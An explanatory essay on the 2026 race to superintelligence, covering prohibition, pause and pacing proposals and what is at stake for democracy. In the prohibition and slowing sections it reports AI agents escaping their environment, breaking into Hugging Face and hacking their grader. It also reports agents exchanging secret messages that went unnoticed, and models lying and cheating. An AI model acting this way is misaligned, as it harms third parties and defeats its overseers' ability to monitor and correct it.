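# Can the Race to Superintelligence Be Slowed, and Can Democracy Survive It?

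## What the race to superintelligence is and what it puts at stake

The race to superintelligence is the competition among companies and states to build artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No such system exists as of December 2026. The companies closest to building one already use AI for much of their research, and some of their senior scientists say the work is moving faster than anyone can make it safe. One worry is that people may lose the ability to correct or stop the systems they build, which specialists call loss of control. The other is that people may keep control of the systems, but only a very small number of them will hold it.

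Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower bar than superintelligence, is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary somewhat. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) compares AGI with the most competent humans, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, means AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work. These differences have begun to matter because OpenAI's leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia were openly invoking AGI's arrival by September 2026, according to Axios in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Rendall and colleagues write that superintelligence would be "perhaps as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice".

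A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Meta is spending heavily to join them. Their main Chinese rivals include Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and the smaller DeepSeek. All of them depend on compute, the processing power used to train and run AI, which comes from specialised chips in data centres.

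Recursive self-improvement could carry AI from the lower bar to the higher one quickly. A model writes research code, runs experiments and sorts the results. Researchers then build what worked into the next model, which does a larger share of the research and does it better. If each cycle takes less time than the one before, progress keeps accelerating, which many writers call an intelligence explosion. How far this process would go is uncertain. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI expects compute and the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks. But even the possibility of an intelligence explosion changes how competitors behave, because a lead of a few months could widen instead of closing.

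### Why a company finds it hard to stop alone

If one frontier developer stops training more capable models while its rivals continue, the first thing it loses is revenue, because customers can switch to a rival's better model. There are plenty of customers to win. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply.

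Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026), nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, 2026). In the third quarter, the four spent over $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier. Not all of this spending goes to AI. Amazon's $78.7 billion for the quarter, for instance, included $51.1 billion for its cloud division. The research firm TrendForce puts capital spending by nine American and Chinese cloud companies at $957 billion for 2026 and projects more than $1.5 trillion for 2027 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026).

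Much of this is hard to undo. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion in future purchases, plus $152 billion in leases that had not yet begun and other obligations. A company with commitments this large needs the revenue from better models, and its chips lose value whether or not anyone trains on them.

Investors do not always welcome the spending. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13% of its share price in a day in late October even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled, and fears about AI spending helped wipe $1 trillion from the Nasdaq 100 index, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell 70% in a year. Investors could in principle slow the race, but they want evidence of returns, and a company that stops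 improving its product has a harder time producing any. In October, the companies were promising to spend more in 2027.

A developer that stops also risks losing staff, since researchers who want to work on the most capable systems can move to a competitor. Others leave because they object to the race, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that both it and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The developer would also give up better tools for its own laboratory. In a hypothetical survey at OpenAI, the median researcher would rather have lost 30% of the team's compute, or 40% of its people, than its frontier coding agents (AI systems that write and run software by themselves).

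A company can therefore believe that the pace is unsafe and keep going anyway. Some chief executives have joined the calls for a slowdown, and Axios describes AI leaders as urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose the restraint that no laboratory can safely adopt alone. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, was more skeptical. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, and said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the reverse. The pressure to keep going can be real and still give companies a convenient excuse.

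### Why governments feel the same pull

States compete for military and economic advantage, a dynamic that predates AI. Scholars of international relations call it a security dilemma. When one state acts to make itself safer, its rival becomes less safe and responds in kind, and both end up worse off.

AI worsens this dilemma in several ways. A state with far better AI might grow much faster than its rivals. It might also neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent by learning to find the rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building a missile defence that stops every missile. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, arguing that countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. But governments have to plan without knowing whether he is right. They also cannot count a rival's AI as they count aircraft or missiles, so they have trouble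 telling whether they are ahead or behind. A government that stopped alone would therefore be staking national security on its rivals showing restraint that it could not see.

American officials have concluded that the United States must win the race. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Rendall and colleagues dispute the premise, judging that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American haste could push China into the race. Bessent's argument could still hold, however, because it requires only a fair chance that China would use an American pause to pull ahead. Formal models differ on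 whether this compels anyone to race.

The two kinds of pressure also reinforce each other. A government afraid of falling behind hesitates to restrict its companies, and companies that dislike rules can cite foreign competition as a reason to avoid them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

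Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race to superintelligence. The first is being overtaken, since at most one side can win and it may not be the side that started the race. The second is war. A state might threaten or use force if it thought its rival was about to gain a decisive lead, and a race would worsen the existing dispute over Taiwan because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The third is loss of control, which has no real precedent in earlier arms races. Nobody yet has a reliable method of alignment, meaning getting AI to pursue the goals people intend, and haste leaves less time to find one. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. This is one insider's judgement and no measurement could confirm it, but it is an unusual estimate to hear from someone in that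 job.

The benefits of superintelligence are also at stake. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who study the effects of rapid AI progress, think that without an agreed slowdown, the world is likely to make a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Any delay would postpone whatever part of that progress would cure diseases or end poverty.

### How fast AI is moving

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of activity for every workday of human labour, though people still set the priorities and chose which results to pursue. The company said it did not yet know how to reach full recursive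 self-improvement safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

OpenAI published more detailed figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimating how often its agents finished research tasks without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
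|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by task, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems but 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds even faster growth. As EconoTimes noted in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so the rise in success does not by itself show that agents became more capable.

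Another measure, taken from the models themselves, is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. To measure the loss, testers give the model text it has never seen and record the probability p that it assigned to each token (a word or part of one) that actually came next. The loss is the average of −log p over all the tokens. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score zero.

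OpenAI published this score for 13 of its models, tested on the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. From 2022 to early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After the trend changed in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

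The bend could be the start of recursive self-improvement. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum writer gw (2026) suggests instead that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then fixed the problem and released two years of accumulated research at once, with spare compute to push it further. If so, the steep line reflects a backlog and would flatten before long. The curve alone cannot show which explanation is right, because it covers so few models and the test uses only one company's code.

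Evidence from Anthropic suggests that catching up is only part of the explanation. In the filing for its share offering, the company said it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy. Meeting it requires overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads a METR investigation of Anthropic as showing that the company has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation. It seems safe to say that AI sped up AI research in 2026, but by how much and for how long is much less certain.

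### Prohibition, pause and pacing

Proposals for relieving the pressure differ, and public debate tends to confuse them. One proposal, a prohibition, is a legal ban on building superintelligence that governments would lift only when developers met stated conditions. It has no fixed end date, and it can allow less capable AI to stay on the market.

A pause is a temporary halt to the development of more capable models. OpenAI made a partial one in the summer of 2026, after its agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. For two weeks it suspended reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its newest models intended for release. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and within a week the number of chips assigned to Astra-class work fell by 59.2%.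 Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed chips. Halting work on one model may therefore do little to slow a laboratory if the chips keep running.

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities improve, without halting development. Under Pachocki's version, each developer would adopt "common limits" on pretraining loss and other measures, and cross a limit only after reaching a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor its AI. Even publishing the numbers has a competitive downside because it shows rivals where OpenAI stands, as Pachocki acknowledged in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with that company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing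 a limit on loss. Pretraining loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, so a developer could in principle stay under the limit and still make its products much more capable.

Bessent's objection that China would not join in applies to all three, but it is weakest against pacing, because a developer that paces itself still makes progress.

### What democracy has to lose

OpenAI says that AGI "must be democratically governed", which concerns who makes decisions about AI. Whether democracy survives the arrival of advanced AI is a separate question, and the answer depends on what counts as democracy.

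Democracy here means four things. Citizens can remove their rulers, and rulers who lose office leave it. The law constrains power, so a court or a legislature can stop a president, a security agency or a very rich company. Civil liberties let people speak, organise, worship and keep a private life without fear of punishment. And citizens' consent matters in practice, because those who govern need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A country could keep holding elections and still lose most of the rest.

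This raises two questions. Can anyone reduce or reverse the competitive pressure? And how can a society gain the benefits of advanced AI without losing democratic government and personal freedom? An answer to one can undermine an answer to the other, since a government might enforce a slowdown by spying on its citizens, and a democracy might win the race but leave superintelligence under the control of a handful of people. There are four competing positions on both questions.

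- **Prohibit:** nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so the law should forbid building one until that changes and the public agrees.
- **Slow:** development should continue, at a pace that safety research and public institutions can match.
- **Stay ahead:** democracies should keep their lead, because an authoritarian state that reached superintelligence first could dictate terms to everyone else.
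- **Spread and adapt:** societies can absorb AI as they absorbed earlier technologies, and wide access protects freedom better than controls that hand power to a few.

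## The case for prohibiting superintelligence

People who want to ban superintelligence share a short text, the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, released in October 2025. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people have signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies modern AI, Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser.

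The first condition concerns danger. The second would keep the ban in place if people still did not want the technology, even after scientists had solved the safety problem.

### Why a ban and not ordinary regulation

The argument begins with how developers make AI. They use an automated training process that adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, instead of writing a model's behaviour line by line. Nobody can read the weights well enough to say why a model made a choice or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that, as a result, nobody can directly give a model a particular goal either. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence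 for two decades. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction.

Their evidence is that developers have failed to solve much easier problems. Users can still coax models into giving answers that developers tried to block. Models also cheat on tasks and lie to users, despite their developers' best efforts to prevent it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 gave prohibitionists a more dramatic example. More than 1,000 agents exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office. These failures make it hard to believe that anyone currently knows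 how to control a superintelligence, though they don't prove that one would be uncontrollable.

With most technologies, engineers learn from accidents. Prohibitionists think this would not be possible with superintelligence, because a system able to outwit its makers could stop them from correcting it after the first serious failure. They say humanity would probably survive a war or an engineered pandemic but could not recover from permanently losing control of such a system. People who never agreed to the risk would suffer the same fate as those who took it.

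One can accept this argument without sharing the book's near-certainty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, and in 2023 Bengio put the chance of catastrophe at 20%. In a survey that year, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at everything would turn out extremely badly. These are educated guesses, and most of the respondents guessed lower. Scher and colleagues argue that even 10% is intolerable, since governments impose strict safeguards on the nuclear industry against accidents hundreds of times less likely that would kill millions of times fewer people. A reader who puts the risk at one in a million can reasonably reject this case for a ban, but one who puts it near 10% will find it much harder to call the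 present pace acceptable.

Governments could not license superintelligence as they license drugs, because regulators would have no test comparable to a clinical trial. As Scher and colleagues point out, regulators do not know how to align advanced AI any more than the companies do. They concede that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies, but defend a ban on superintelligence as an exception.

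### What people could still have under a ban

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, made the fullest case for doing without superintelligence in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay of March 2025. Aguirre distinguishes three properties of an AI system: how intelligent it is, how many kinds of task it can do, and how far it can act without supervision. He sees the danger in systems that combine high levels of all three. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is superhuman at one task but can do nothing else, so it poses no threat of seizing control. Aguirre would let developers keep building tools like this, but would make them strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties. He would also cap the computation used to train any one model at 10²⁷ operations and limit how fast it can run.

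In September 2026 Aguirre put the idea into language that a legislature could adopt. *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) quotes that language with approval. Developers could keep making narrow tools, and general systems well below the frontier in software development, hacking and autonomy. They could build something more capable only after showing a competent independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control it.

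The line was easier to draw when Aguirre first proposed it. The chatbots of early 2025 had extensive knowledge but did little unsupervised. The coding agents that now do much of OpenAI's research are strong on all three counts, so a ban on the combination would take away systems that companies already use every day.

A ban would also deprive the public of some benefits, at least for a time. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a technology policy think tank, objects that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower prices for families. Prohibitionists answer that narrower tools can deliver most of these benefits, but nobody has measured how much. Much of the rapid progress that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect would presumably come from AI that does research in every field at once, and a ban would postpone that AI. The prohibitionists' best reply is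 that people would still get the delayed cures eventually, but could not recover from extinction.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025 to show what the Statement's prohibition could look like in practice. The agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence while letting people keep using existing AI. AI improves through larger training runs and better methods, so the draft restricts both.

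The limits on training use a count of floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums that chips perform while a model trains.

| Computation used to train a new model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with approval, and under monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

The upper limit is low. Two openly available models from 2025, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took roughly four and five times as much training. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher, which suggests how uncertain the right number is.

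A limit on computation also weakens over time, because better methods let researchers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. The draft therefore prohibits research that advances AI towards superintelligence and research that would make cheating easier to hide. Inspectors would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. The research ban resembles censorship more than any other part of the draft, because it would forbid some scientists to pursue ideas, and its authors expect that the list of restricted subjects may grow.

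Under the third numerical limit, nobody could keep hardware with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training, but in practice achieves perhaps half that. Sixteen of them would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations, the threshold for approval, and about four years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for prohibition. So a small hidden cluster could train a model that should have had approval, but it could hardly train a prohibited one unless its owners linked it with others.

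The United States and China would have to join the agreement first. Together they would form an Executive Council to govern it, and they could admit other powerful states later. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. It is unclear whether the two countries would ever sign, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will does not yet exist.

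To begin monitoring, intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use and surprise inspections, and would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Owners would then move large clusters into monitored facilities. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of this work and allow more uses. The United States and China would each keep the right to verify compliance independently, since neither would trust the other's assurances. How well these checks would work and how they would affect privacy are large questions in themselves.

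If a state refused to join, members would first offer it security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. If that failed, they would cut off its supply of chips and chipmaking equipment, and could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they would disrupt its attempt to build superintelligence, possibly through sabotage or military force. The treaty could therefore start a conflict, and its defenders would have to argue that a race to superintelligence is more likely to start one.

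The halt has no end date and would last until people had developed and put in place adequate protections against the risks, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades. The limits could change at any time after the agreement took effect.

The paper described its scheme in late 2025 as technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could undermine it. It called for the halt to come before AI could automate AI research. A year later, OpenAI's agents were doing part of that research unaided. Governments that adopted the draft now would have to restrict the use of some existing models as well as the training of new ones, or accept that the existing models might help someone get around the limits.

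### The bill in Congress

On 23 September 2026, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced an American version of the ban in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. In May, Sanders had urged Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, to make progress towards a treaty banning superintelligence, according to his office's *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*.

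The sponsors had narrowed their main definition by then. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary that Sanders and Casar released on 3 September, proposed to ban AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have covered AGI too. The bill they introduced covers systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It also covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

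This ban would be permanent. A separate, temporary pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, ten times the limit in the draft treaty. The pause would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president could therefore prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit their plans before development and get final approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

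The most far-reaching part of the bill deals with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, including the ability to:

- automate AI research or greatly accelerate it
- get round restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six, including for use inside a company.

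Del Schlangen argues in Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) that the bill would outlaw AI that people already use. The evidence is the sponsors' own press release, which described today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Lawyers might argue about whether the speed-up at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill would ban a model that automates research either way. Schlangen also objects that the criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

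Schlangen appears to be right about the wording. The deception criterion alone could cover most frontier models, given how often researchers have observed them lying. Before the objection was raised, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of the medical breakthroughs he hoped for, which is the closest the sponsors have come to an answer. His assurance holds for systems like AlphaFold, but not for a general-purpose model that can also write research code. A supporter could point out that the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might remove the forbidden trait and apply for a charter. This may be feasible for knowledge about weapons, but it is difficult to see how a developer could remove the ability to automate AI research without making the model much worse at programming in general.

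Supporters could instead accept that the bill covers existing models and say that this is its purpose. Sanders says that companies are already losing control of their technology, and his office notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all promised to halt or pause development if it outpaced their safeguards. This position is coherent, but it makes the bill a ban on much of today's frontier AI, which is broader than its title suggests.

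Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, which he thinks some Republicans might support. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the larger bill. According to Reason, that bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, so a shorter bill would need a better definition than Casar has offered so far.

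The full bill has not become law and faces "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Trump opposes tighter government control of AI. Several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal with China, called for "a more measured approach". Marcus, a cognitive scientist who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, opposes the ban as too broad and says that a permanent unilateral ban would guarantee that the United States fell behind. Marcus was responding to the first, wider definition, but the objection to permanence applies equally to the bill as introduced.

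### The public's right to refuse

Prohibitionists regard the present race as undemocratic and think a company that built superintelligence without public consent would wrong everyone else, even if the system were perfectly safe. A few companies are trying to build something that could end most people's working lives, or all human life, and no electorate has authorised them. Sanders objects to leaving the future to a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" and says that "the American people and people throughout the world must determine that future".

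In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published with the Statement, 64% said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured the current fast and unregulated development. The institute has an interest in the result, and the 64% combines people who would accept superintelligence under certain conditions with people who would always reject it. The poll also does not show how many would keep their answer if they expected China to carry on. Still, wording alone cannot explain a gap of 64% to 5%, and opposition to the industry crosses party lines. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Bannon both oppose data centres.

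How the public would give its consent is less clear. The Statement requires "strong public buy-in" without specifying whether a poll, a referendum or a legislative vote would count, or whether one country could decide for the rest. Sanders and Casar's bill leaves the decision to Congress, which would have to repeal the ban to permit superintelligence. The language Marcus borrows from Aguirre would leave it to an independent authority that judges safety, with no separate test of whether people want the technology.

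The draft treaty raises the hardest version of this problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think the race creates more, since AI could be used for mass surveillance and propaganda. At first, the US and Chinese governments would control the limits on everyone's AI. Americans could vote out only their own government, Chinese citizens could vote out neither, and other countries would have to wait to be invited onto the council.

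## The case for slowing development without stopping it

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes the risk of catastrophe seriously but opposes both a ban on superintelligence and a pause. He would rather have the race continue more slowly. People who take this middle position think everyone needs more time. Safety researchers need time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones, and an early halt would leave them without such models. Legislatures, courts and security teams need it to deal with one advance before the next arrives.

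### Why Amodei came round to slowing down

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause, but Amodei thought a pause made little sense then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world and were poor at deception and hacking, and he compares trying to fix their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models a "gold mine" because they misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes developers could greatly reduce the risk if they had an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities and spent it on alignment.

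Two developments in 2026 persuaded Amodei that developers had to slow down as well as spend more on safety. AI began to speed up AI research across the industry, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Although the timing is guesswork, he is extrapolating from behaviour that has already occurred.

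A skeptic could use the comparison with bacteria against him. If studying the models of 2023 taught researchers so little about today's, studying today's may teach them little about a superintelligence. This is a reason to prefer slow development to a halt, since researchers would always have recent models to study. It also means that they might learn what they need to know about each model only after building it.

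Institutions also struggle to keep up with AI. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to say hello. A bill can take longer to pass than a new generation of models takes to build, and regulators who rely on quarterly reports could miss problems that arise between them, as Leicht warns in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and long a proponent of acceleration, said after the Hugging Face break-in that developers may have to pace AI so that society has time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

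Leicht adds that one can want slower development without wanting strict safety rules. If AI advances faster than the government can respond, frightened politicians may take control of the whole industry, so even a technology enthusiast might accept a speed limit to avoid that.

### From three steps to a draft law

In a September essay, Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen in strict order. Each frontier developer would give outside safety assessors, called embedded evaluators, the kind of access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with government support because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators immediately.

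On 30 November he followed this with an outline for a federal law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, bases it on five principles:

- **Risk assessment:** developers would assess the dangers each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test every frontier model.
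- **Embedded evaluators:** the law would require every frontier developer to admit them.
- **A speed limit:** developers would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing the frontier:** the government would block models that crossed a capability threshold without matching gains in safety and security.

According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, these rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would let the government block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. This matters because a developer can race without selling anything, by using its best model internally to develop the next one.

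Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". He thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. He says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed developers could make advanced AI safe.

### What a speed limit would restrict

Recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. For years, Anthropic has used AI to make its chips' arithmetic more efficient and to write code that filters training data, and Amodei does not want to outlaw that. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without people intervening or understanding the process. No AI can do this yet, but Amodei thinks one may soon be able to, and that it would be dangerous for any company to allow it.

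His waiting period separates the two. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Training could continue, and older models could keep doing research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, during which the new model may still do safety and security work.

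If each model helps to build the next, the wait limits how many can be built in succession each year. A 90-day wait would allow only about four, however fast the models worked, while a 60-day wait would allow about six and a 14-day wait about 26. Anthropic's 14-day wait would therefore prevent an intelligence explosion within days but still allow a very fast one. The company's wait is much shorter than the one its chief executive recommends for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to investors' demand for models that keep pace with rivals.

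The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimates that a 60–90 day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are the middle values of very wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait is generous because it assumes that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only significant improvements, so a developer might evade the rule by improving its models in small steps, unless the agency counted them together.

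Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Constantin reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026). Lifland's model suggests that the postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. Both could be right, because six weeks may take away a good part of Anthropic's lead but barely change when dangerous AI arrives.

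### Other ways to slow down

Leicht sorts proposals for pacing into input limits, which restrict resources such as compute; safety gates, which developers must pass before going further; and speed limits, which cap how much progress is allowed at a time. Amodei's law combines a speed limit with a safety gate. Three other proposals differ from it in what they would restrict and who would be in charge.

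| Proposal | What it limits | Who decides | Time it would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's law | Use of new models in AI research, and models that outrun their safeguards | The US government | A year or two, he hopes |
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | How capable anyone's AI may become | The United States and China together | About ten years |
| Wenger's cap | Gigawatts of new data centres | The United States and China, by agreement | "Significant", with no figure |
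| Carlsmith's option of restraint | Nothing until the need arises | Developers and governments | Depends on how they use it |

AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes year by year how governments could delay superintelligence until 2040. Its six authors, who include former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, recommend this course but do not expect governments to follow it. In AI Futures Project's timeline, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without the deal at the centre of the scenario.

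In the Plan A scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and move almost all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. Existing companies keep training and selling models, but must keep them below a capability ceiling that the two governments raise together. Companies publish their research, though not their models' weights, and dozens of them catch up with the leaders. In the mid-2030s the ceiling stops rising for a long period, at about the level of the most gifted humans. Huge numbers of AIs at that level then work on alignment, inside data centres designed to contain them, before development resumes.

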